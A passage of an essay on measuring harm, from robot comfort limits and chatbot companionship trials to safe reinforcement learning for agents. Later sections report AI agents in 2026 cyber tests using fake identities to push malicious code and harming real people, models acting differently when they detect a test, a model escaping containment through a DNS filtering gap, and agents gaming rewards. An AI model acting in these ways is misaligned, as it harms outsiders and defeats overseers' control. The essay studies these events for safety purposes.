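Sixteen years after Arai's proposal, designers have values to borrow but no limit that an inspector could enforce. The values also differ. Arai recommended a distance of more than 2 metres from a person, but Wang and colleagues took 1.2 metres as the ideal when they trained their walking robot, based on studies of how far apart people like to be.

They also treated comfort and safety differently in training. Coming within 0.8 metres of any obstacle broke a constraint, and the budget for breaking it was zero. The 1.2-metre comfort distance appeared only in the reward. Keeping that distance earned up to 1.5 points per step, compared with up to 2 for moving at the commanded speed, so the robot could give up some comfort when that earned more reward elsewhere. Yet under the paper's formal definition, a policy is comfortable only if the robot never leaves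 the comfortable region once it is there.

Some researchers think that a real limit is possible. Hamad and colleagues want robots that are certifiably safe both physically and psychologically. They describe a framework that combines the Safe Motion Unit, which uses injury data to keep impacts safe, with the Expectable Motion Unit, which keeps the probability of a flinch within a range that the designer can set. The experiments behind the Expectable Motion Unit varied the robot's speed and its distance from the person, and recorded how often people made an involuntary movement out of startle or surprise. In simplified form, the robot can then use the highest speed that keeps this frequency acceptable:

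$$v_{\max}(d)=\max\{\,v:\ P(\text{flinch}\mid v,d)\le p\,\}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the person, $v$ is the robot's speed, and $p$ is the highest probability of a flinch that the designer will accept. The formula handles speed and distance together, unlike Arai's separate values. An observer can also see a flinch without asking anyone how they feel. A flinch matters for physical safety too, because someone who jerks a hand away may hit it on something else.

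Flinching is still a narrow measure, because a robot could keep within $p$ while a worker was tense for a whole shift but never flinched. Someone also has to choose $p$, just as ISO's committee had to choose a percentile for pain. If $p$ is 1% and the robot makes 1,000 movements near a worker in a shift, then without habituation the worker would flinch about ten times. Habituation should lower that number, so whoever sets the limit also has to decide whether it should protect people on their first day with the robot or after a month beside it.

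## Can a chatbot's harms to its users be measured as pain was?

The pain trials worked because experimenters could raise the force in small steps, and each volunteer could report pain and end the test within seconds. A chatbot affects its users only through what they read or hear, and harms such as loneliness or dependence may take weeks to develop. Researchers have found ways to set a dose and measure responses in large groups of volunteers, but they have made less progress on deciding when to stop a test.

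### Friendliness as a dose

The closest counterpart to the Mainz plunger comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what happens when a chatbot behaves more like a friend, for instance by joking, simulating emotion and showing an interest in the user. Instructing a model to be friendly gives only a rough dose, and users can talk it out of the role. The team instead changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. In simplified form,

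$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

where $h$ stands for the activations, $v$ is a "steering vector" that makes the model friendlier, and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda=0$ the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very friendly, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In a preliminary study with 297 people, friendliness rose in a straight line with $\lambda$.

Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. These are the average differences between the friendlier versions (above zero) and the colder ones (below zero):

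| Outcome | Effect of the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How well it seemed to understand the user | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Emotional health | No significant difference |
| Social health | No significant difference |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at about $\lambda=0.5$ and were lower at 1, perhaps because users found the friendliest version excessive. A designer who found $\lambda=1$ acceptable therefore couldn't assume that 0.5 was too, whereas if a plunger doesn't hurt at one force, smaller forces on the same spot won't hurt either. The team estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

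Dose can also be measured by the number of conversations. In the first session the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones. After four weeks of daily use, friendliness had raised people's wish for future AI companionship by almost 6 points. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, it had made no difference to that wish a month later.

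### Did users get worse?

The four-week study found no effect on emotional health. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably tiny. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who'd had a single conversation, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit rather than direct harm, though they hadn't randomly assigned people between the four-week and single-conversation studies.

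An earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also found little effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine groups, which differed in whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and in whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Participants talked to the chatbot daily for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The first version, released in March 2025, reported some effects of the assigned conditions. The revised version reports no significant effects on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

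People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. This could mean that heavy use is harmful, or that people who are already struggling use chatbots more. Since all nine groups used a chatbot, the trial also couldn't show how participants would have done without one.

Some newer trials have found small effects. In a three-week trial of 1,364 American adults, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with whatever users thought, with a neutral chatbot, a challenging one and no chatbot. On average, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the sycophantic group fell below the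 neutral group's average, instead of the 50% expected with no effect.

The sycophantic group also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where approval could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so effects in ordinary use may be smaller.

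Other trials suggest no harm, or a benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group chatted daily with Replika, a companion app, while another did a word task. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among its 183 participants after 21 days. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with a well-being app became less lonely over a semester. Students without the app also became less lonely, but more slowly. Without that comparison, the researchers could have credited the app with the whole improvement.

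Results also depend on which response researchers choose to measure. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went back to the 981-person trial and looked at whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. Personal conversations with the chatbot had shifted their preference from humans towards AI. Whether this is a harm depends on what happens to their friendships, and the 28-day trial was too short to tell.

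Longer observation of ordinary users might help, but researchers would have to measure the dose instead of setting it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with people. The first survey asked users to name one main purpose for their chats. Many had several, so the second survey asked them to rate each purpose separately. Because the questions differed, a change in users' answers is hard to interpret as a change in dose.

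### Averages and individuals

Chatbot trials give different doses to different people and compare the averages. Unlike the studies of pain volunteers, they don't measure each person's threshold, so a committee can't set a limit at the 75th percentile of thresholds.

Kirk and colleagues tried to get closer to individuals by following each person's ratings over the month. In 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations rose while enjoyment fell, a pattern the team regards as an early sign of dependency. They then calculated a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

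$$\text{NNH}=\frac{1}{p_1-p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of people with the pattern among those who got a friendlier version, and $p_0$ is the share among those who got a colder one. The result was 23, so one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a friendlier chatbot, a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. Combining a friendlier chatbot with emotional conversations lowered the number to 11.

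This comes closest to a population figure for chatbot harm, and regulators could use it to compare products. But the pattern shows only the direction of two trends, not how severe the harm is. Someone whose sadness rises from 10 to 12 as the novelty wears off could fall into the same category as someone who can no longer put the phone down.

### How often it happens in real conversations

Serious harm is probably too rare for trials of this size, so AI companies look for it in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as inaccurate beliefs, or judgements and actions that don't fit a person's own values. One AI model screened the conversations and a stronger one graded them. The grades for two of the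 seven scales look roughly like this:

| Grade | Distorted beliefs | Reliance on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot is accurate and corrects mistakes | The user manages normally without it |
| Mild | It flatters, or lets a small error pass | Some discomfort without it |
| Moderate | It endorses a doubtful belief | Distress and difficulty when it's unavailable |
| Severe | It confirms a delusion or invents information | The user can't function without it |

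Conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. This figure measures potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to do. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message the chatbot wrote. They found that 0.048% of conversations showed beliefs that had become distorted, and 0.018% showed actions that the user's own values didn't support. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret something may never return to the chat to say so.

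More than 95% of the AI grades were within one level of a human's grade. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader who marked every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of the human except in the severe cases. The study also counts conversations rather than people, so it can't show whether someone is becoming more dependent from one week to the next.

Users' ratings don't solve the problem, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. People may enjoy a conversation that is misleading them, whereas a volunteer under the plunger wanted the pressure to stop when it began to hurt.

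OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users instead. It reports that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, with some overlap between the two groups, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

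OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such rates considerably. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 users are in distress, and a detector finds 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags about 190 people in total, nearly twice the true number. If the false alarms double, it flags about 290, although nobody's condition has changed. Even a perfect count wouldn't show that the chatbot caused the distress, because some people in any large population are in distress.

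A randomised trial could separate cause from coincidence, but it would have to be very large. With the usual statistical standards (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

If a chatbot doubled the rate of a crisis from $p_0=0.15\%$ to $p_1=0.30\%$, $n$ would be about 15,600 people per group, more than seven times the number in Kirk and colleagues' entire four-week trial.

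### Simulated users and clinicians

Researchers can put a simulated user through a crisis without hurting anyone, much as roboticists use dummies to test dangerous blows. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment, uses deliberately extreme simulated users who are cut off from other people and depend almost completely on the chatbot. People disagree about whether companion chatbots are good in general, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should encourage such isolation and dependence.

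OpenAI likewise built its test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, but a tester can use them to compare two models on the same hard cases.

Someone still has to decide which replies are bad. For OpenAI's October 2025 update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which statisticians allow for with Cohen's kappa:

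$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies, $p_e$ would be 0.5, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80%, $p_e$ would be 0.68 and kappa would be 0.19. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair".

OpenAI's results for emotional reliance also vary with the method. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than with the older model GPT-4o. An automated test put the share of acceptable replies at 97%, up from 50% for the previous version of GPT-5, or 94% fewer failures. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a reduction of about 80%. These numbers don't contradict each other, because the conversations and baselines differ, but none of them measures harm to a person. The automated test used simulated users,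 who can't become lonelier, and the clinicians judged the replies rather than their effects on readers.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues partly checks automated tests against effects on real people. They confirmed with such tests, before and during the trial, that the sycophantic and neutral chatbots behaved very differently, and participants noticed the difference. Yet three weeks of use changed participants' satisfaction with other people by only 0.2 standard deviations. So a large difference in a test of replies can correspond to a small average difference in users, and nobody has a reliable formula for converting one into the other.

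### When to stop

Drug researchers face a similar problem when they give a new medicine to people for the first time. In cancer research a common procedure is the "3+3" design. Before the trial, the researchers define which side effects are too severe and how long they will watch for them, often three or four weeks. Then they follow these steps:

1. Give the lowest dose to three patients.
2. If none has a severe side effect, move up to the next dose with three new patients.
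3. If one does, give the same dose to three more, and move up only if none of those three is affected.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose are affected, stop increasing the dose. The next lower dose is normally the highest that the researchers will recommend.

If a dose causes severe side effects in a share $p$ of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is

$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^5.$$

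That is 91% for $p=0.1$, 49% for $p=0.3$ and 17% for $p=0.5$. The design is crude, but everyone knows in advance what will end the escalation.

This method would miss the worst harms from chatbots. If a crisis affects 0.15% of users, there's a 99% chance that none of six people at a given dose would have one. Stepping down to a lower dose helps only if that dose does less harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, stepping down from $\lambda=1$ to 0.5 would have moved people to the dose that produced the most attachment.

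Chatbot trials do have protections. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants' welfare throughout. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental health support, the system tried to recognise anyone at risk of self-harm and offered links to emergency care, according to Refractor's *AI in Health*. These measures help a person in trouble, but it is hard to find a chatbot trial with a published level of distress at which researchers would lower the dose or end the trial.

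Payment can also give participants who feel worse a reason to continue. In the Replika trial, participants earned a weekly bonus of $5 for five days of use and $10 for all seven, and anyone who used it on fewer than four days risked being dropped. Ibrahim and colleagues paid $10 extra for completing all 12 sessions. Researchers need people to finish because anyone who quits a chatbot trial leaves a gap in the data, whereas volunteers in the pain trials supplied the measurement by stopping.

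Consent is also less complete than in the pain trials. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't tell participants which style of chatbot they were using, because someone who knows a chatbot is built to agree may discount its praise.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Outside trials, a chatbot update can reach millions of people within a day. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI missed these problems before release.

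Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and how much they used it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk and were researching emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and released the update.

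Over the next two days OpenAI watched how people used the model, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Some people may have had the new version for up to five days. OpenAI's account describes the model's behaviour but gives no number of users harmed.

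A drug trial expands after the first few patients show no serious side effects. OpenAI also tried its model on a few users first, but it went ahead with the wider release because they liked it. Users' approval is a poor way to check for harm from sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them.

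OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also proposed an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to try a model early and give feedback. These volunteers would be closer to the consenting participants in a pain trial than users who don't know they are part of a test. In October it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

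### Harms with and without a unit

Loneliness, anxiety and low mood look measurable in roughly the way pain was. Psychologists have established questionnaires for them, and researchers can assign doses at random and publish the spread of results. The main gaps are that three or four weeks may be too short, and that the trials by Kirk and Ibrahim and their colleagues recruited adults from the general population, not teenagers or people in a crisis. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, so chatbots regularly have conversations with vulnerable people.

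Psychosis and suicide attempts have clinical definitions, so researchers can count cases. But no ethics committee would let them increase users' exposure until a case occurred, so they have to rely on records from real use and on simulated users.

Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring dependence. Kirk and colleagues look for rising sadness and falling enjoyment, while Sharma and colleagues grade how well someone manages without the chatbot. OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence in terms of craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and would miss it badly, but still sees friends and goes to work, might be dependent by Kirk and colleagues' definition but not by the others.

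Distorted values are even harder to measure, because the harm is a departure from what a person really cares about. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in 1.5 million conversations. Either such harm is very rare, or people whose values have shifted don't notice and so leave no sign of it in the transcript.

Even a good scale must be linked to lasting harm before anyone can base a limit on it. ISO could use pain because pain usually comes before a bruise. To find such a link for chatbots, researchers would have to follow people who feel increasingly sad at the end of conversations and record how many later lose friends or become ill. So far, Kirk and colleagues have shown that this sadness is associated with wanting more AI companionship, which isn't in itself an injury.

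## How can an AI agent learn what not to do without doing it?

A software agent can delete a firm's records or send a message in someone's name, and one such action may do all the harm at once. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would learn that the action is bad by taking it. Engineers can give a robot arm ISO's limits, but nobody has a table of the commands that a software agent must not run. The agent has to learn from people's judgements, and for about a decade researchers have looked for ways to collect those judgements before anyone gets hurt. The early experiments mostly used video games, where mistakes harm no one.

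### A person with a veto

The most direct method is to let a person veto dangerous actions until a program can take over. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, set this up as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, while the game runs slowly enough for a person to check every frame.
2. If the action looks catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent loses points for having proposed it.
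3. After four and a half hours, the researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
4. The Blocker takes over, the game returns to full speed, and the Blocker stays on for good.

The Blocker is a safety filter like those used on robots. Like a control barrier function, it replaces only the actions it classifies as unsafe, but it learns to classify them from examples instead of using a formula. The team set its threshold so that it missed as few catastrophes as possible, even if that meant blocking some safe actions.

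Losing is normal in Atari games, so the team chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In Pong the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

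Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could gain points by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back through part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked different from the rest of the game, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20.

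Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for catastrophic actions without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept drifting, sometimes reaching 0.3. A filter therefore has to stay on after training, however well the agent seems to have learned.

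The cost in human time is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Had the team started with an agent that well behaved, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. This is awkward for present-day software agents, which usually behave well and only occasionally do something terrible.

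The method also works only for harms that someone can prevent at the last moment. A person can veto a command that would delete a backup, but can't keep a user from becoming dependent on a chatbot by vetoing a single reply.

Newer work in robotics automates more of the overseer's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to interrupt the robot, which correction to make and when to hand back control. It keeps learning while the robot does, so unlike the Blocker it can adapt to new behaviour, and a person can still take over if it fails. RLIF, an earlier method in the same line, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the robot learns to avoid behaviour that leads to interventions even if the person's corrections aren't good.

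### Judging behaviour that hasn't happened

A Blocker gets its examples only when the agent attempts a catastrophe. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid the wait by making the examples up. Their method, ReQueST, works like this:

1. Record what happens when someone or something acts in the environment, and train a model to predict the result of each action.
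2. Use this model to generate imaginary sequences of behaviour, and ask a person to label each moment as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Train a reward model on the labels, and repeat step 2 until the person is satisfied with what it has learned.
4. Only then let the agent act, planning with both models.

Random imaginary sequences would mostly be uninformative, so ReQueST searches for useful ones. It looks for the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

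$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how informative the person's label would be, $p$ is how likely the sequence is according to the prediction model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism matters. The search uses four versions of $J$ in turn. They favour sequences that the reward model is unsure about, rates very highly, rates very badly, or has seen nothing like before. The highly rated ones are useful because some of them are loopholes, which a person can mark as bad before the agent exploits them.

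In a simple navigation test, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that used labels only on real behaviour never encountered the trap in training, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues designed the test to require labels on imagined behaviour, and a program with access to the right answers supplied those labels. They also collected the data for the first step through random actions, which could themselves cause harm outside a simulator.

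Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced both the random actions and the simulated labels with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off the edge. Two further jobs, 10 hours in all, consisted of watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for how well each one was going. The agent then had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. These were the results in the arena with the open edge:

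| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | In training, only the contractors' own mistakes |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900 before it learned to avoid the edge |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of its 100 test episodes |

Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, counting the contractors' falls, but the agent collected one fewer apple per game. The prediction model didn't need recordings of accidents. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained one and repeated the whole procedure, the agent was about as safe.

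In a second arena, an ordinary learner's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The learner pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high value, and it ate hardly any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because people had marked contact with the blocks as bad in the imagined clips.

Rahtz and colleagues note that their method relies partly on near misses, much as SafeOpt relies on warning signs. When a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, there is no such warning, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Many software actions come without warning too. A file, for example, is intact until a command deletes it. The method also requires people to recognise unsafe states, and Rahtz and colleagues expect this to fail for future systems that tamper in ways nobody notices.

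ReQueST resembles learning in simulation, except that its simulator is learned from data. Wendl and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 with their race car, which also practised inside a learned model.

### A separate score for harm

Imagining behaviour is much easier for a chatbot than for a robot, because a chatbot's behaviour is text. A developer can generate a harmful reply and have someone judge it without sending it to a user. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), already does this. People compare replies, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. But because each reply gets a single score, a dangerous reply can still score well if it is very helpful.

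*Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the two judgements. People say which reply is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful, and each set of answers trains its own model. With $x$ for a user's request and $y$ for the reply, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's adjustable numbers, $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ is the harm score and $d$ is the limit. This is the constrained decision problem from robotics, with each reply scored once, when it's complete. In training, the two scores combine into one:

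$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big(c(x,y)-d\big)$$

Training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ automatically, as constrained learning algorithms for robots adjust their penalties. Suppose $d$ is 1, a risky reply has a helpfulness of 5 and a harm score of 3, and a cautious reply has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm score of 0. The risky reply has the higher overall score at $\lambda=0.5$, 4 to 3.5, but the cautious reply has the higher score at $\lambda=2$, 5 to 1.

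The developer sets the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes $d$ as a "predefined safety threshold", so it is fixed before training, just as the 140-newton limit is fixed in advance for a robot's controller. The people who label replies also influence the limit, because their answers determine what a harm score of 1 means. Unlike a newton, that score has no meaning outside the model that produced it, so a limit that suits one harm model may be far too loose for another. No experiment on users links the score or the limit to the point at which a reply begins to hurt someone.

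The constraint also limits only the average harm across replies, so it can be met despite a very harmful reply if many others are harmless. The harm model may also underrate that reply because it learns from comparisons, the weakness that Li, Ruan and Geng found in robotics.

Successors to the method tighten the constraint or make it simpler to apply, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of them. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of only its average. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of the moving multiplier, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images.

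LARA, the 2026 method, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its reply. This makes it closer to a robot's safety filter, since a developer could adjust the trade-off without retraining anything. It still depends on the harm score being right.

### Emulated tools and sealed environments

An agent's command takes effect as soon as it runs, while a harmful reply does nothing until someone reads it. An agent that practises with a real mailbox therefore sends real mail. Developers can instead connect it to an emulated tool, a program that responds as the real one would but changes nothing outside the test. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used one language model to emulate the tools while another acted as the agent. When the agent asked to transfer money, the emulator wrote a plausible confirmation, and a third model judged whether the request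 had been dangerous. Testers can set up a new situation this way by describing it, without writing code to simulate each tool.

Like a crash-test dummy, an emulated tool takes the harm in place of a person, and like a robot simulator, it lets the agent repeat a mistake as often as necessary. It also has the weaknesses of both. If it understates the harm a dangerous command would cause, the agent learns that the command is harmless, and nobody finds out until the agent uses the real tool.

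A language model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it, which a robot arm tested on a foam hand can't do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated setting whose records the models could not reliably tell apart from those of real use. Such a setting helps to show what an agent would do when it believes its actions have real consequences.

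The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent trained among simulated people may treat real people as part of the exercise, and something like this seems to have happened in July 2026.

### Actions that can be undone

Some protection is possible even when nobody knows which actions are harmful, because an agent can prefer those it can reverse. In 2017 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks at once, the job itself and getting back to the starting state. Before each step, the agent estimates how well it could get back afterwards, and goes ahead only if

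$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)\ge q_{\min},$$

where $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, and $q_{\min}$ is a minimum that the designer chooses. Otherwise it stops and returns to the start. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues later proposed a penalty for actions that put previously reachable states out of reach, so that an agent wouldn't smash a vase merely because nobody had told it not to.

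The robotic counterpart is the safe stop. Thumm and Althoff's shield allows a movement only after checking that an emergency stop can follow it. Similarly, a software agent could run a command only after checking that a restore works. SafeMimic's reversed movements and the fallback policy in Wendl and colleagues' algorithm have recently extended this idea.

The agent learns this estimate from experience, so it can misjudge what it can undo, especially early on. Reversibility is also a rough guide to harm. Emptying a spam folder is permanent but usually harmless, and deleting a cruel message doesn't undo the harm if the recipient has already read it. The rule works best for damage to data, where a backup restores what was lost.

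### The July 2026 cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks by putting an agent in a simulated computer network and asking it to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it ran seven models through 122 such attempts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these attempts took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

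In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Such projects keep outside contributions separate until someone approves them, so the agent's proposal was still reversible when a person reviewed it. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

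The agents didn't break out of their test environment. AISI had isolated it from its own systems but had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools. This was like fencing a robot cell off from other machines but leaving it open on the side where people walk. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full capabilities. It had judged this setup acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

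AISI didn't forbid social engineering in the instructions, because it thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need the rule. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. Other agents misbehaved with correct instructions, so the mistake explains only part of the misbehavior.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A model can therefore give the right answer about a constraint and still break it, so testing its answers is a poor substitute for limiting its actions.

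Newer models behaved better in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either could produce good behaviour in a sealed environment.

Anthropic has also described four other incidents, in which the boundary failed differently. It says Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the real internet. Training an agent to take more care with real people would help little if its operators had told it that no real people were involved.

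AISI now has to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer controls on what an agent can reach, checks that each task has a permitted solution, and live monitoring that can block an action as it happens, much as the Blocker did in 2017. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, which is also the principle behind robot shields.

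### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model got past its containment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and that the kill switch also failed. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had raised separate concerns, after another security incident and early signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

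This gap resembles the one at the top corner of the screen in Road Runner. In both cases, the filter covered the routes its makers had thought of, and a system searching for a higher score found one they had missed.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains these models without live internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. It also has its strongest models attack the containment to find gaps first. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are a good reason to keep searching and to doubt that the search has found every gap.

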